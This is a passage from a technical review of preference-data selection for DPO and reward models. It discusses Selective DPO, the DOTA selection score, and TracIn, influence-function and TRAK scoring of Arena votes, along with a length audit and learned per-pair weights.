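The length correction reduces the gains from 16.4 and 9.8 points to 12.0 and 6.7, so roughly 30% of the raw improvement is related to longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. The DPO results also come from another paper, which used its own training settings. The researchers also ran both sides of a comparison themselves, which is more reliable. Dropping the difficult pairs improved all four models they tested, on two datasets, although they used a reward model to judge the results.

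Difficult pairs could be harmful because their labels are wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, but performance still fell when training reached them. They conclude that labelling errors are not the main problem. However, the test rules out only that most of these labels are wrong, and a large minority still could be. If 40% of them were wrong, swapping every label would leave 60% wrong. Pairs with two equally good responses would also do little good with either label.

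The researchers' explanation is that difficult pairs are beyond the model's capacity. As evidence, they report that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce this pattern. A larger model may notice differences between responses that a smaller one cannot.

Dropping difficult pairs can also remove a whole skill from the data. Many of the difficult pairs concern mathematics. Mistral-7B solved 30.4% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems after DPO on all the pairs, but only 14.5% after Selective DPO on 50% of them. Keeping 60% raised this to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers that were correct but in the wrong format.

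Their results also qualify the claim that a pair's value depends on the model. In 40 training runs with four models, they tracked when each of 300 test pairs became correctly ordered. The pairs reached this point in a very consistent sequence, even between models. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the ranking helped, but slightly less than the larger model's own ranking. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the pair and partly on the model.

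Other recent work has reached similar conclusions about the most difficult examples. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that removing some of the hardest prompts improved models that train on their own responses. In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that ambiguous pairs can dominate the DPO gradient when the starting model is far from human preferences.

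The opposite rule worked in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), by a separate team led by Chi Zhang. Their method, DOTA, favours pairs in which the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The score is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In each round, Llama-3-8B generated new responses, a strong reward model labelled them, and training used the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. The resulting model averaged 61.8 on open-ended tasks and 42.7 on tests with fixed answers. Training on all the pairs gave 62.0 and 42.4, and random selection gave 57.2 and 39.3.

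The source of the responses may explain why difficult pairs helped here but not in Gao and colleagues' experiments. UltraFeedback's responses come from many other models, and some may be unlike anything the trained model could write. In DOTA, both responses come from the trained model itself, so it can already write the better one. The labels also come from one of the best open reward models, which probably makes fewer mistakes.

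The argument behind the score is weaker than the results. DOTA presents the score as a stand-in for the size of the DPO gradient. But every pair has the same weight at the start of each round, so the gradient's size depends on $g_w-g_l$, which the difference in log-probability does not determine. The score also depends on length, because DOTA deliberately does not divide by the number of tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a pair with a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected response scores 100, and a pair with those lengths swapped scores −100. DOTA may therefore select many pairs with a long chosen response. The gains on tests with fixed answers suggest that this does not fully explain the results.

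### Selecting Arena votes for a STEM target

Driss and colleagues tested influence on a larger and noisier dataset of 155,577 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which they used to train a reward model with half a billion parameters. The target was a set of preferences about science, mathematics and coding (STEM), labelled by annotators with relevant expertise or by checking whether the mathematics was correct. They used 6,796 of these pairs to choose the training data and another 6,796 to test the result.

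They compared three ways of scoring the Arena pairs. TracIn adds up the dot products between a pair's gradient and the target gradient over several saved models, which is the formula LESS started from before it rescaled the gradients. The second method approximates the influence function with an inverse Hessian. The third, TRAK, compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers and computes

$$q_i^\top\,(Q^\top Q+\lambda I)^{-1}\,q_{\text{target}}$$

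where $q_i$ is the compressed gradient of pair $i$, $q_{\text{target}}$ is that of the target loss, and the rows of $Q$ are the gradients of all the training pairs. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that are common in the training data, much as the matrix $V$ does in ActiveDPO.

For example, suppose the matrix in brackets has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and the target gradient is $(1,1)$. A pair with gradient $(2,0)$ has a dot product of 2 with the target, and one with gradient $(0,1)$ has a dot product of 1, so TracIn ranks the first pair higher. TRAK scores them 0.02 and 0.25, which ranks the second higher, because many other pairs already push the model in the first direction and another one adds little.

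For each method, the researchers kept between 10% and 99% of the pairs and trained a new reward model on them. They repeated the kept pairs to match the size of the full dataset, so every model trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the test loss and the share of kept pairs in which the preferred response was shorter.

| Method | Loss, 10% kept | Loss, 90% kept | Shorter preferred, 10% kept | Shorter preferred, 90% kept |
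|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% | 41.3% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% | 40.1% |

A reward model that gave every response the same reward would have a loss of 0.693. When trained on only the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, the reward models for all three methods had far higher losses, so they were often confidently wrong. Removing the 10% with the lowest scores gave all three methods a lower loss than unweighted training on the full dataset, which had a loss of about 0.68. Both results fit those for the lowest and highest thirds of UltraFeedback.

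Repetition probably contributed to the losses at 10%, since each pair appeared ten times. Repeating the pairs keeps the amount of computation equal, but it gives the model many chances to memorise a small set. The result at each keep fraction comes from a single run.

### The length audit

Annotators preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all the Arena pairs and in 39.9% of a random tenth. TracIn's top tenth had twice that share. The skew had almost vanished by 90%, as it must when a method keeps nearly everything. Counting words instead of characters gave the same pattern. (The main text of the paper describes the selected preferences as skewed towards longer responses, but the counts show the opposite.)

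The researchers suggest that this could do harm because a reward model trained on pairs in which the shorter response usually wins can learn to use length as a shortcut. It would then give a very low probability to the correct answer whenever the longer response is better, and each such mistake would add a lot to the loss.

Driss and colleagues say that the audit is descriptive and does not show that length caused the original preferences or the poor results. In their figures, influence functions had a much smaller skew than TracIn (57.2% against 80.6%) but a slightly higher loss. The skew in TRAK's top tenth was within about five points of the full dataset's, yet TRAK's reward model still did much worse than one that scored every response equally. Length skew may have made the results worse, but it cannot account for most of TRAK's poor performance.

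It also matters how often the shorter response wins in the STEM target. If experts often prefer a short correct solution, a method that matches the target should select more such pairs, just as LESS chose short responses for MMLU. The researchers plot the target's share alongside those of the selected pairs but don't give the number. But the test losses suggest that matching the target is not the main explanation. The test pairs come from the same sources as the target, so a reward model that had learned the right preference for brevity should have done well on them.

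Two more training runs could measure the effect of length directly. One would use the tenth of pairs that TracIn ranks highest, with pairs removed until the shorter response is preferred in 40% of those left. The other would use random pairs in which the shorter response is preferred 80% of the time. If length is the reason TracIn's pairs produce a poor reward model, the first run should produce a much better one and the second should produce one about as bad.

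TRAK's smaller skew may come from its inverse matrix, which discounts gradient directions that are common in the training data. If many Arena pairs push the reward model to favour longer or shorter responses, the directions that do this are common, so TRAK discounts them, whereas TracIn has no such correction. This explanation would fit the results, but the audit did not test it.

### Learning a weight for each pair

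The method that Driss and colleagues propose keeps every pair and learns how much weight to give it. Training with weights $w$ minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$, where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the loss on pair $i$. If $\mathcal{A}(w)$ is the model that results and $L'$ is its loss on the target, the weights change by

$$w\leftarrow\big[w-\eta\,\nabla_w L'(\mathcal{A}(w))\big]_+$$

The plus sign means any negative weight becomes zero. The gradient is taken with respect to the weights, and computing it requires differentiating through the training process. All weights start at 1. The researchers divide each run into ten segments, update the weights after every segment, and go through the whole run several times.

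A small example shows why this differs from ranking by influence. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the target loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Two similar pairs each move the parameter by 0.6 times their weight. At the start both have high influence, because each moves the parameter towards 1. But training on both at full weight takes it to 1.2, which is too far. The derivative through training depends on where the parameter ends up, so using it to adjust the weights lowers both to about 0.83, which brings the parameter to 1. A method that kept the pairs with the highest influence would keep both at full weight.

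Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method. These losses correspond to typical predicted probabilities of 56% and 54% for the response the annotators preferred. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. The improvement is consistent but modest, and all these reward models still had low confidence in their predictions for most STEM pairs.

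Differentiating through very short segments of training, close to single steps, gave significantly worse results, so longer segments seem to be important. Influence scores that estimate the effect of one step have a similar limitation.

The weights can overfit to the target set, just as DPO overfitted on the highest-influence third. With a target of 3,000 expert-level Arena pairs, the first few updates improved the test loss, but further updates improved only the target loss. A developer therefore needs pairs from outside the target set to decide when to stop.

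A developer with good STEM pairs could train on them instead of using them to learn the weights. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses with a smaller Arena set. For every number of STEM pairs they tried, they got the best result by using 250 to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

Learning weights takes more computation than selection. On a set of 77,000 votes, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours before it offered a better trade-off between cost and loss than the alternatives. To spread this cost, the researchers also learned a rule that computes a pair's weight from its text. It takes the embeddings of the prompt and both responses, joined into a vector $\phi(z)$ of 4,608 numbers, and sets

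$$w(z)=\log\big(1+e^{\,\mathbf{a}^\top\phi(z)+b}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$ are learned in the same way as the separate weights were. The rule performed about as well as one weight per pair. A rule learned with the half-billion-parameter model and 45,000 votes also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, including when they trained on the full set of 155,577 votes, most of which the rule had never processed. All of these models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so this does not show that the rule would work for a very different model.

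Earlier experiments mostly reduced embeddings to a cosine, a fixed formula that ignores the target. In this experiment, the embeddings contained enough information to assign useful weights once gradients had determined how to use them. The length audit did not cover the learned weights, so it is unclear whether they favour pairs in which the shorter response wins.
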